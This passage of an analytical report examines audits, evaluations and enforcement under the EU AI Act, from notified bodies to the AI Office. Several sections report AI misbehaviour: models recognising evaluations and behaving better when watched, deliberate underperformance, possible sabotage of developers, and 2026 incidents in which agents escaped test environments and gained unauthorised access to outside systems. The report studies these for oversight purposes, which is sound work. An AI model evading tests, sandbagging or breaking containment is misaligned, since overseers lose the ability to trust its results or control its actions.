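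The restriction protects companies, whose model may be their most valuable asset, and many requirements can be tested without opening the model. The false match rate, for example, can be measured from inputs and outputs. But if someone has manipulated the training data so that the system never recognises a person wearing a particular pattern, ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. Because the results would look fine, the laboratory would struggle to show that the tests were insufficient. The rule would then require the auditor to have grounds for suspicion before opening the model, even though opening it is the method most likely to provide those grounds.

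A provider that builds its product on another company's model may not have the model's parameters. The written agreement that the Act requires between the two companies would then also have to give the auditor access to them, or the provider could be unable to complete the audit.

For AI in regulated products, the notified body instead follows the procedure in the product law and adds parts of Annex VII, including the rules on data, tests and model access. The July 2026 amendment added the assessment and later surveillance of the quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues, describing the Act before that change, question whether various product procedures suit AI at all. Their concern seems justified where the body examines one sample of a product, since a software sample may be out of date within a week. The added checks on the quality management system should help with this.

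Notified bodies don't yet share an audit method, so two of them could still audit the same system very differently, and a provider can look for the least demanding method. VDE, a German certification organisation, describes a planned standard, prEN 18285, that would set out the phases of an assessment and the kinds of evidence needed for each requirement. iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a European technical report, covers how EN ISO/IEC 17065, the existing standard for product certifiers, could apply to AI.

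### Certificate, refusal and appeal

If the system meets the requirements, the laboratory issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate identifies the provider and the system, and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions. It must also contain the information needed to check the system in use. The Act doesn't specifically require a digital fingerprint of the model file, but one would be useful because an inspector could compare it with that of the version running in the station.

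The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a certificate to four years for an Annex III system such as face recognition, and to five for AI in a regulated product. The provider can have it extended after a reassessment, each time for up to the same limit. A certificate issued in December 2027 could still be valid in late 2031, when attackers may have methods of fooling cameras that nobody had tested for.

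If the system doesn't meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the refusal must explain what is wrong with them, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Suppose the notified body finds that a face recognition system was trained on very few older faces and often mistakes one older woman for another. The provider would have to improve the data, retrain the system and pay for another assessment. Adding a warning to the instructions wouldn't be enough.

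Under Article 45, notified bodies must inform one another of certificates and quality system approvals they have refused, suspended or withdrawn, so a provider can't easily conceal a refusal from the next auditor.

Article 44 requires an appeal procedure but doesn't specify who hears the appeal, how long it may take or whether the reviewer can order a new audit. Certifiers accredited under EN ISO/IEC 17065 must already have appeals reviewed by people who weren't involved in the original decision. This is quick and the reviewers understand the subject, but they work for the organisation whose decision they are reviewing.

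The Act also does not specify who may appeal. The procedure covers decisions "on conformity certificates issued", and a provider would have little reason to challenge a certificate it wanted, except over its conditions, so perhaps a competitor or a group representing passengers could appeal too. If only providers can, the procedure will correct audits that were too strict but not those that were too lenient.

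### After the certificate

Under Annex VII, the notified body must periodically audit the provider's quality management system and give the provider a report on each audit. It may enter the premises where the provider designs and tests the system, and it can choose to run more tests on certified AI systems. Annex VII doesn't set a minimum frequency for the audits or require any of them to be unannounced.

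The company must also report changes to the product that could affect its compliance or purpose. The laboratory decides whether a change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Replacing the software's face-matching component would probably need a new assessment. Adding support for a new camera that produces similar images might need only a supplement. A supplement expires with the certificate.

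This arrangement depends on the company recognising which changes matter and reporting them. An engineer who speeds up the matching by lowering the image resolution may not think of it as a compliance question, although it could raise the error rate for people far from the camera. An auditor could look for unreported changes by comparing the release history with the company's reports.

If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the company fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. It must give reasons for its decision, and the company can appeal.

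### The client pays the auditor

The provider chooses and pays the notified body. According to Jacobs and colleagues, scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. An auditor with a reputation for refusing certificates may lose clients to a more lenient one. The pressure to be lenient is greatest when a single client has many products and returns every few years.

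An experiment in another field supports this concern. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't isolate the effect of who paid the auditors. European certifiers also work under closer supervision than the Gujarat auditors did.

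The Act's safeguards deal mainly with other conflicts of interest. Article 31 bars an auditor from owning a stake in the product or certifying a system it advised on, and an authority can punish careless work by withdrawing the designation. The Act doesn't cap fees, make providers change auditors after a set number of years or assign auditors at random. The certificate goes into the EU database, but the audit report goes to the provider, so outsiders can rarely tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

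In one small area, the provider pays for the outside assessment but the Commission chooses the notified body. This applies when the Commission entrusts notified bodies with assessing systems under the AI Office's supervision. The provider can't reward a lenient body with more business, and the Commission can take the work away at once if the body does it badly. Extending this arrangement to all outside assessments would be a plausible reform, but the Commission would need staff to allocate the work, and providers couldn't choose the auditor who knows their technology best or is free soonest.

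### The breast implants that passed their audits

The best-known failure of a notified body involved the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which had approved the quality system of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP sold implants in many countries and filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP's founder later went to prison.

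TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. In that period it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. The records could have shown that PIP bought far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In *Schmitt* (2017), the court held that a notified body had no general duty under the old medical device rules to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act when there was evidence that a device might not comply. National law determined whether patients could claim damages from a negligent auditor. The German claimant lost, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

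TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, and audits in general are vulnerable to such deception. An auditor who checks procedures at an agreed time will mostly catch careless companies, because dishonest ones can prepare. Software makes the deception easier because there are no physical materials to hide. A company could show the laboratory one version of its face recognition system and install a faster, less accurate one in the station.

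Annex VII gives auditors more powers than TÜV Rheinland seems to have used, including access to the data, further tests and access to the premises, but most of these are optional. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, adopted after the scandal, requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. This requirement will cover AI in medical devices, which follows the device procedure, but the maker of a face recognition system will get such visits only if the notified body decides to make them. For software, an unannounced comparison of the installed version with the certified one would probably reveal more than a visit to the office.

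### Whether there will be enough auditors

The same medical device reform introduced stricter rules before there were enough auditors. The regulation entered into force in May 2017, and the first notified body was designated under it in January 2019. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, about one for every four applications. Another 22,793 certificates, issued under the old rules, were due to expire by May 2024, 17,095 of them in the first five months of that year.

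Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe, so in March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and to the end of 2028 for others. The auditors were only partly to blame for the delay, since many manufacturers applied late or with incomplete files.

Team-NB expects something similar with AI. Starting in early 2027 would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices before August 2028. It warns of bottlenecks, differences between countries, and more complex assessments because the standards are late. Without a standard, an auditor has to work out with each manufacturer what counts as adequate accuracy. Medtech Insight's trade article *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also reports that some countries are behind in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies.

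The medical device figures support what Team-NB says about the difficulties, although it has reason to stress them because it speaks for companies that would like an easier designation. The AI requirements for devices begin in August 2028, between the two extended deadlines of the earlier reform, so the same notified bodies may have to finish thousands of postponed device assessments while they learn to assess AI.

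There is even less time for face recognition, whose requirements apply from 2 December 2027. If designations start in early 2027, a new laboratory would have less than a year to get designated and complete its first audits, without the interim power that bodies under product laws have. There are far fewer of these systems, and those already on sale can stay on the market until their design changes significantly. But a new provider that can't rely on standards has to wait if every notified body is fully booked.

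## Evaluating a general-purpose model under the Code of Practice

The provider of an advanced language model evaluates the model itself, usually with help from outside testers, rather than going to a notified body. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable and sends a report to the AI Office. The Act only outlines this procedure. The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and companies can choose to sign.

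### Two articles and a voluntary code

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless they pose systemic risk.

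Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, mostly those above the computation threshold. Their providers must reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the models and evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The article doesn't specify a test or set a required score.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers these duties in three chapters. The Transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani, covers documentation, and another chapter covers copyright. The Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), divides Article 55 into ten commitments. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But the safety chapter states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance,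 so a signatory could follow it and still breach the Act.

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it has to meet its transparency and copyright duties by other means. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai weren't on the list either. The list has become a little shorter since August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures.

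Refusing to sign the Code of Practice doesn't exempt Meta from Article 55. Meta has to show the AI Office that its own method is adequate, without relying on a text both sides have already accepted.

### Setting the tiers before the tests

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers a free template.

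The provider then identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

- **Weapons:** the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, for instance by explaining how to grow a dangerous virus.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model, for instance because it has copied itself to other computers.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale attacks, for instance by finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid.
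- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers, for instance through thousands of personalised conversations before an election.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. Models that act on their own need particular attention. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it belongs in the systemic-risk category.

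For each risk, the provider writes scenarios, such as one in which a biology graduate without laboratory experience wants to produce a virus, and sets risk tiers. For the four risks above, the tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do. The model must not yet have reached the highest tier. The Code contains no tiers of its own, but in an invented example, a tier for biological weapons might begin where novices with the model's help get twice as far in planning an attack as novices with only a search engine.

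The Framework must state which safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Such forecasts were a main topic at a meeting of the signatories and the AI Office, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a report by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

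Setting tiers in advance serves the same purpose as setting a hiring tool's pass mark before the test. But a provider may revise its Framework, so it can still move a tier its next model is about to reach. It has to record the change and the reasons in a log that the AI Office receives, which makes this harder to do quietly.

Commitment 8 also requires the company to decide who is responsible for what. One way to comply is to have an executive who monitors risk and doesn't also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist because this division of responsibilities was the part of the commitment that most needed clarifying.

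### What a sound evaluation requires

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter sets three conditions for scientific rigour. Internal validity means the result is right for the test itself, which it would not be if the model had seen the answers in training. External validity means the result is also evidence of how the model behaves outside the test. A model that finds flaws in short practice programs, for example, might do much better or worse on a bank's software. Reproducibility means other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

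A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing out an ability is called elicitation, and testers may do it by giving the model more time to reason, better instructions, additional training or tools such as a web browser. Under the Code, they must elicit abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse the model, and give it the kinds of tools it will have in real products. They should also test a version with as few safeguards as possible, because they could otherwise mistake a refusal to discuss viruses for a lack of knowledge about them.

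The number of attempts alone can change the result. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is:

1 − 0.8^*k*

If a model succeeds on 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 99% chance in twenty. The 20% matters to a customer who wants a correct answer the first time, while the 99% matters to an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight companies' practice with the Code and recorded some weapons tests with results over five attempts and cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text the model could use.

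Under the appendix, testers should, for example, have a relevant doctorate, have developed a widely used evaluation method or have worked in the field for three years. For most risks and methods, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for testing. Where appropriate, testers also need access to the model's internal calculations and to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering. They need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to fix software bugs that would lower the model's score.

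If a provider relies on safeguards to make a model acceptable, it must also test those safeguards. A filter that blocks a question about viruses in plain English might let the same question through in code or in another language.

### When outsiders must test the model

Providers must have independent external evaluators test the model as well, with two exceptions.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must not score higher on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The provider also must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. A reference model has normally been through the whole procedure, but one released before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can also serve if the provider knows it well and has no reason to think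 its risks unacceptable. This exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. A company's most capable new model should rarely qualify, because it usually scores higher than earlier models.

A provider may also go ahead without external evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. This exemption is reasonable for a risk that few people know how to test, but the provider decides who counts as qualified and could set criteria so narrow that nobody meets them.

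The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which would limit this discretion. It presented the system to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Participants wanted clearer criteria for financial independence, among other points. The Code rules out evaluators who depend financially on the provider, but it sets no limit on the share of an evaluator's income that may come from one client.

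An evaluator's contract can also limit what the public learns. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5 as well as the final candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The testers worked under confidentiality agreements and needed the company's approval to publish pre-release results, though METR did publish its full report.

The Code is stricter about testing after release. Providers must then give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt from these requirements too.

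### Deciding, reporting and watching

The provider combines the test results with other evidence, such as expert interviews and past incidents, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, this estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". The provider then compares the estimate with its risk tiers and must include a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves later or someone gets round the safeguards.

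A model that reaches a tier can still go on sale. The provider can add the safeguards its Framework prescribes for that tier and assess the risk again. If the risk remains unacceptable, the provider must hold the model back, restrict access to it or withdraw it.

Some companies' Frameworks include a "marginal-risk" clause, which lets a provider consider exceeding its usual limits if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model. Supporters argue that holding back achieves little once the same ability is available elsewhere. But if every company can point to the least careful one, that company in effect sets the limit for all of them. The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that such clauses were only for exceptional circumstances and needed appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

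The provider explains its decision in a Model Report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It includes the relevant test results, any available reports from external evaluators and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss a problem. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random samples would contain no cheating 59% of the time (0.9^5). The AI Office can ask for more samples.

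The provider must give the AI Office its Model Report by the day of release. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The Code does not set aside time for officials to read the report before release, so they may be raising questions when millions of people are already using the model. For its most capable models, the provider must normally update the report at least every six months. The public gets at most a summary, which the provider has to publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

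After release, the provider monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents in which it was involved, directly or indirectly:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

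The provider must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. The reporting period starts when the provider learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. A provider could therefore delay reporting by not looking for incidents, so the Code also requires it to search sources such as media reports and incident databases. Incidents are harder to find when anyone can download the model, because the provider can't see what people do with it on their own computers.

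### One release decision, from tier to launch

Model Reports are confidential, but companies also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how such a decision works in practice. The company has since released stronger models.

One of Anthropic's tiers concerned AI research, which falls under the Code's loss-of-control risk because a model that improves other models could escape supervision. A model would reach this tier if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. The company had automated tests to rule this out. One test required the model to make a piece of software run faster, and a 300-fold speed-up corresponded to about 40 hours of work by a human expert. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up of tools and instructions.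 With the standard set-up, its speed-up was less than half that, which put it below the 300-fold mark.

The model had also passed most of the other automated tests in this area, so those tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the tier. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached the tier and released it with the safeguards it already used for its strongest models. It published a separate report on whether the model might sabotage its developers' work, and judged that risk very low but not negligible.

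The survey was sensible because people who work with a model every day notice weaknesses that tests miss. But it is weak evidence for a release decision. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample, zero out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17% of staff holding the opposite view. The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Under the Code, a provider could submit this reasoning in a Model Report, and the AI Office would have to decide whether a tier based on such a survey is "measurable".

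### Why a reassuring result can be wrong

Before that release, the research group Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for signs that it would deceive or work against its users. It found no serious misconduct, but the model often remarked that it was probably in a test. This made the result weak evidence, since a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

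In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That model is now old, and newer ones are probably better at it.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal patterns that seemed to represent the idea of being in a test. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, so at least part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

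Results about a model's abilities have a different weakness, because they depend on how much effort goes into the test. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the limit on the text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. An attacker would need only money, not skill, to raise the limit in the same way. If a provider's next cyber tier began at half the steps of such an attack and its model completed 40%, a 59% gain would take the model to about 64%, well past the threshold.

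The Code requires testers to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms, and to match the resources of likely attackers, but nobody yet has a reliable way to show that they have succeeded. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first joint guidance from a network of ten members, including the EU, and still listed the evaluation of AI agents among the open challenges. The "state of the art" standard that the Code applies throughout therefore guarantees rather little for now.

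### How much outsiders should see

Many external evaluators have only been able to send a model questions and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this is not enough. Evaluators with access to the model's parameters can search for harmful behaviour far more efficiently than by guessing at questions, and can retrain the model to reveal abilities that its safeguards hide. Documents about the training data and the company's own tests help them decide where to look. The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports the paper's case, because it required more than sending questions and reading answers.

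Companies worry that deep access would expose them to theft and the loss of trade secrets. Someone who copied the parameters could run the model without any safeguards, and a spy could bribe or hack each additional person with access. Casper and colleagues replied that evaluators can have deep access without receiving a copy, either by working on the company's premises or through a connection that lets them run experiments but not download the model. This addresses most of the concern about theft but less of the concern about trade secrets, because an evaluator who has seen a new training method could later use that knowledge at a competitor.

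The Code requires providers to give external evaluators "adequate" access, which can include the model's internal calculations. But the provider weighs that access against security and makes the first judgement about what is adequate.

In 2026 the debate turned to evaluators who work inside the company. The heads of several leading AI companies called for such evaluators, and more than 100 researchers and others then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories asked for evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, control over their own conclusions and protection from retaliation. Companies would be able to remove sensitive details from a report, but only for a limited set of reasons and through a time-limited process.

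The AI Office plans a workshop on the subject in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves nearly everything open, including how long evaluators should stay and whether reports should mark what the company has removed. It also raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and requiring cooling-off periods. Both make sense because an evaluator who spends a year among a company's engineers may start to see its risks as they do, or hope for a job there.

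Meta refused to sign the Code but could still end up with outside auditors. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Meta is one of six companies in an agreement with the White House under which AI labs are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. However, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

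One proposed remedy is to grade the audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Today a company can call its model "externally evaluated" after a few weeks of questions or after months of work with full access, and a published level would let outsiders tell these apart. The Code doesn't use such levels. The AI Office is asking whether embedded evaluators should have public qualification tiers, but these would grade the evaluators rather than the depth of the audit.

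### What counts as failure

A provider most clearly fails under the Code by releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable by the provider's own criteria. It also breaks its commitments if it tests carelessly, skips external evaluation without a valid exception, leaves relevant results out of the Model Report or misses an incident deadline. No test score by itself counts as a failure. Because the Code is voluntary, the legal question after a failure is whether the provider has breached Article 55, and the provider can still argue that it met the article's requirements in another way.

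Two companies could get the same result on the same test and reach opposite decisions while both complying with the Code, as they could under the draft standards for high-risk systems. Suppose each company's model doubles the share of novices who can plan a biological attack. One company has set its risk tier at a doubling and holds its model back until it has better safeguards, while the other has set its tier at a fivefold increase and releases its model. The second company would have to justify its tier to the AI Office, but it wouldn't have to use the first company's.

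Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that providers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She wants a public classification of these choices, so that providers have to disclose them as choices and others can compare them, but she doesn't propose common limits.

A company that earns money from a model is poorly placed to decide how much harm society should accept from it, and that amount doesn't change with each release. Tests do go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's did, and a limit written into the Code in 2025 might have been meaningless a year later. That is a good argument for leaving the tiers to providers, though it mainly counts against fixing particular tests. The AI Office could narrow the differences between providers' tiers without rewriting the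 Code by comparing the Frameworks it receives and asking the provider with the most lenient tier to explain it.

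## Inspections by the AI Office and national authorities

Companies carry out or pay for most assessments under the AI Act, so it matters whether public officials can check the results. The AI Office has been able to check those for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. National authorities will check most high-risk systems, but the requirements for those systems don't apply until December 2027. The first inquiries therefore concern general-purpose models, and the most prominent one followed incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

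### From a conversation to a fine

The AI Office does the investigating, and the Commission takes the formal decisions. They have five main tools:

| Tool | What it allows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Talking to the provider before a formal step | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demanding documentation and anything else needed to judge compliance | The request states its purpose and deadline |
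| Evaluation (Article 92) | Testing the model | The information was insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Asking the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider has had a chance to answer preliminary findings |

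Suppose the AI Office doubts a provider's claim that a filter stops its model from helping people make biological weapons. The Office could ask the company's engineers how they tested the filter, then formally request all the results. If it still had doubts, it could consult the AI Board and run its own tests. The Commission could then ask the provider to improve the filter. The provider could also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

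Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but oddly it doesn't mention the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. If a provider tests its model carelessly, the Commission can fine it, but the AI Office may have to do the proper testing itself before the Commission can demand better safeguards.

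The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, and one with €100 million could pay up to €15 million. The breach must be intentional or negligent but need not have harmed anyone, so a company can be fined just for refusing access or sending misleading information.

### What the inspectors may see

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how evaluations and proceedings work. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

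Access can range from sending the model questions to examining its source code, its parameters (weights) and the computers it runs on. It can include all the access the provider's employees have. Officials may also inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. This would let the AI Office repeat Anthropic's experiment on test awareness without relying on the company's account.

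Notified bodies and the outside evaluators under the Code of Practice face stricter limits on access than the AI Office, whose access only has to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the connection. A slow connection could make a serious test impossible. At 50 tokens a second, a single run of 100 million tokens, the limit in some of the UK's cyber tests, would take 23 days.

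The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging of what the officials do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might train its model to answer them well without making it any safer. However, providers also use logs to detect theft. The regulation reduces the risk of theft by requiring outside experts to maintain security protocols, but a provider without logs still has no record of its own if it later disputes the results.

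When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider their contracts with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. It also looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources. None of these ties automatically excludes an expert. An absolute ban would rule out many of the people who know how to test advanced models, because they learned by working with the companies. A provider may object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

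### Urgent measures and the right to reply

The Commission can request information and evaluate a model before it formally opens proceedings that may lead to a fine. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market. To order them, it needs a prima facie finding of a breach (one the evidence supports at first sight) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

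A company might go to court to challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention such measures, and an implementing regulation is supposed only to fill in the details of a law. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The uncertainty matters because interim measures are the only tool designed for cases where waiting for a full investigation would be dangerous.

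Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply is limited to 50 pages, not counting annexes with evidence. Three weeks is short if the AI Office has spent months testing a model, though the company can ask for an extension.

The company can ask to see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document mentioned in them, with other parties' secrets blacked out. As a rule, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full file, and they may not pass on what they learn. This protects a competitor whose test results are in the file, but the engineers who know the model best might not see all the evidence about it. The company can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

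The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, whom the European Commission appointed for renewable terms of 24 months. No country may have more than three experts on the panel. The members include Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who worked on the Code's safety chapter, and Miles Brundage, who proposed grading audits by depth.

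The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority and must give reasons. The Commission may then request information, evaluate the model, ask for measures or place the model in the category, but it doesn't have to, and it can also act without an alert. An alert therefore mainly makes it harder for the Commission to justify doing nothing.

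The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider if at least a third of its members (20 of 60) agree. The Commission may appoint members as evaluators without an open call, but it would need to check some of them carefully for conflicts of interest. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic before the model's release in February 2026. If he evaluated an Anthropic model, the Commission would have to consider any contract between Apollo and Anthropic in the preceding 12 months.

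### The first case

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's agents gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

The AI Office's first requests for information covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in September. The Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that some providers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

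In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. Among other things, the Office wanted to know whether providers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

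The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the requests to the two companies on 25 November. The Commission had asked about every instance of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The scientific panel contributed questions. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

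Asking about every instance was sensible, because a company that has disclosed one escape may have had others. It also gives the Commission another possible ground for a fine, because omitting an incident from the answer is itself a breach, even if the law turns out not to cover the incident.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not yet used its powers to evaluate a model or order interim measures in this case, and it has not found that either company broke the law.

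### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

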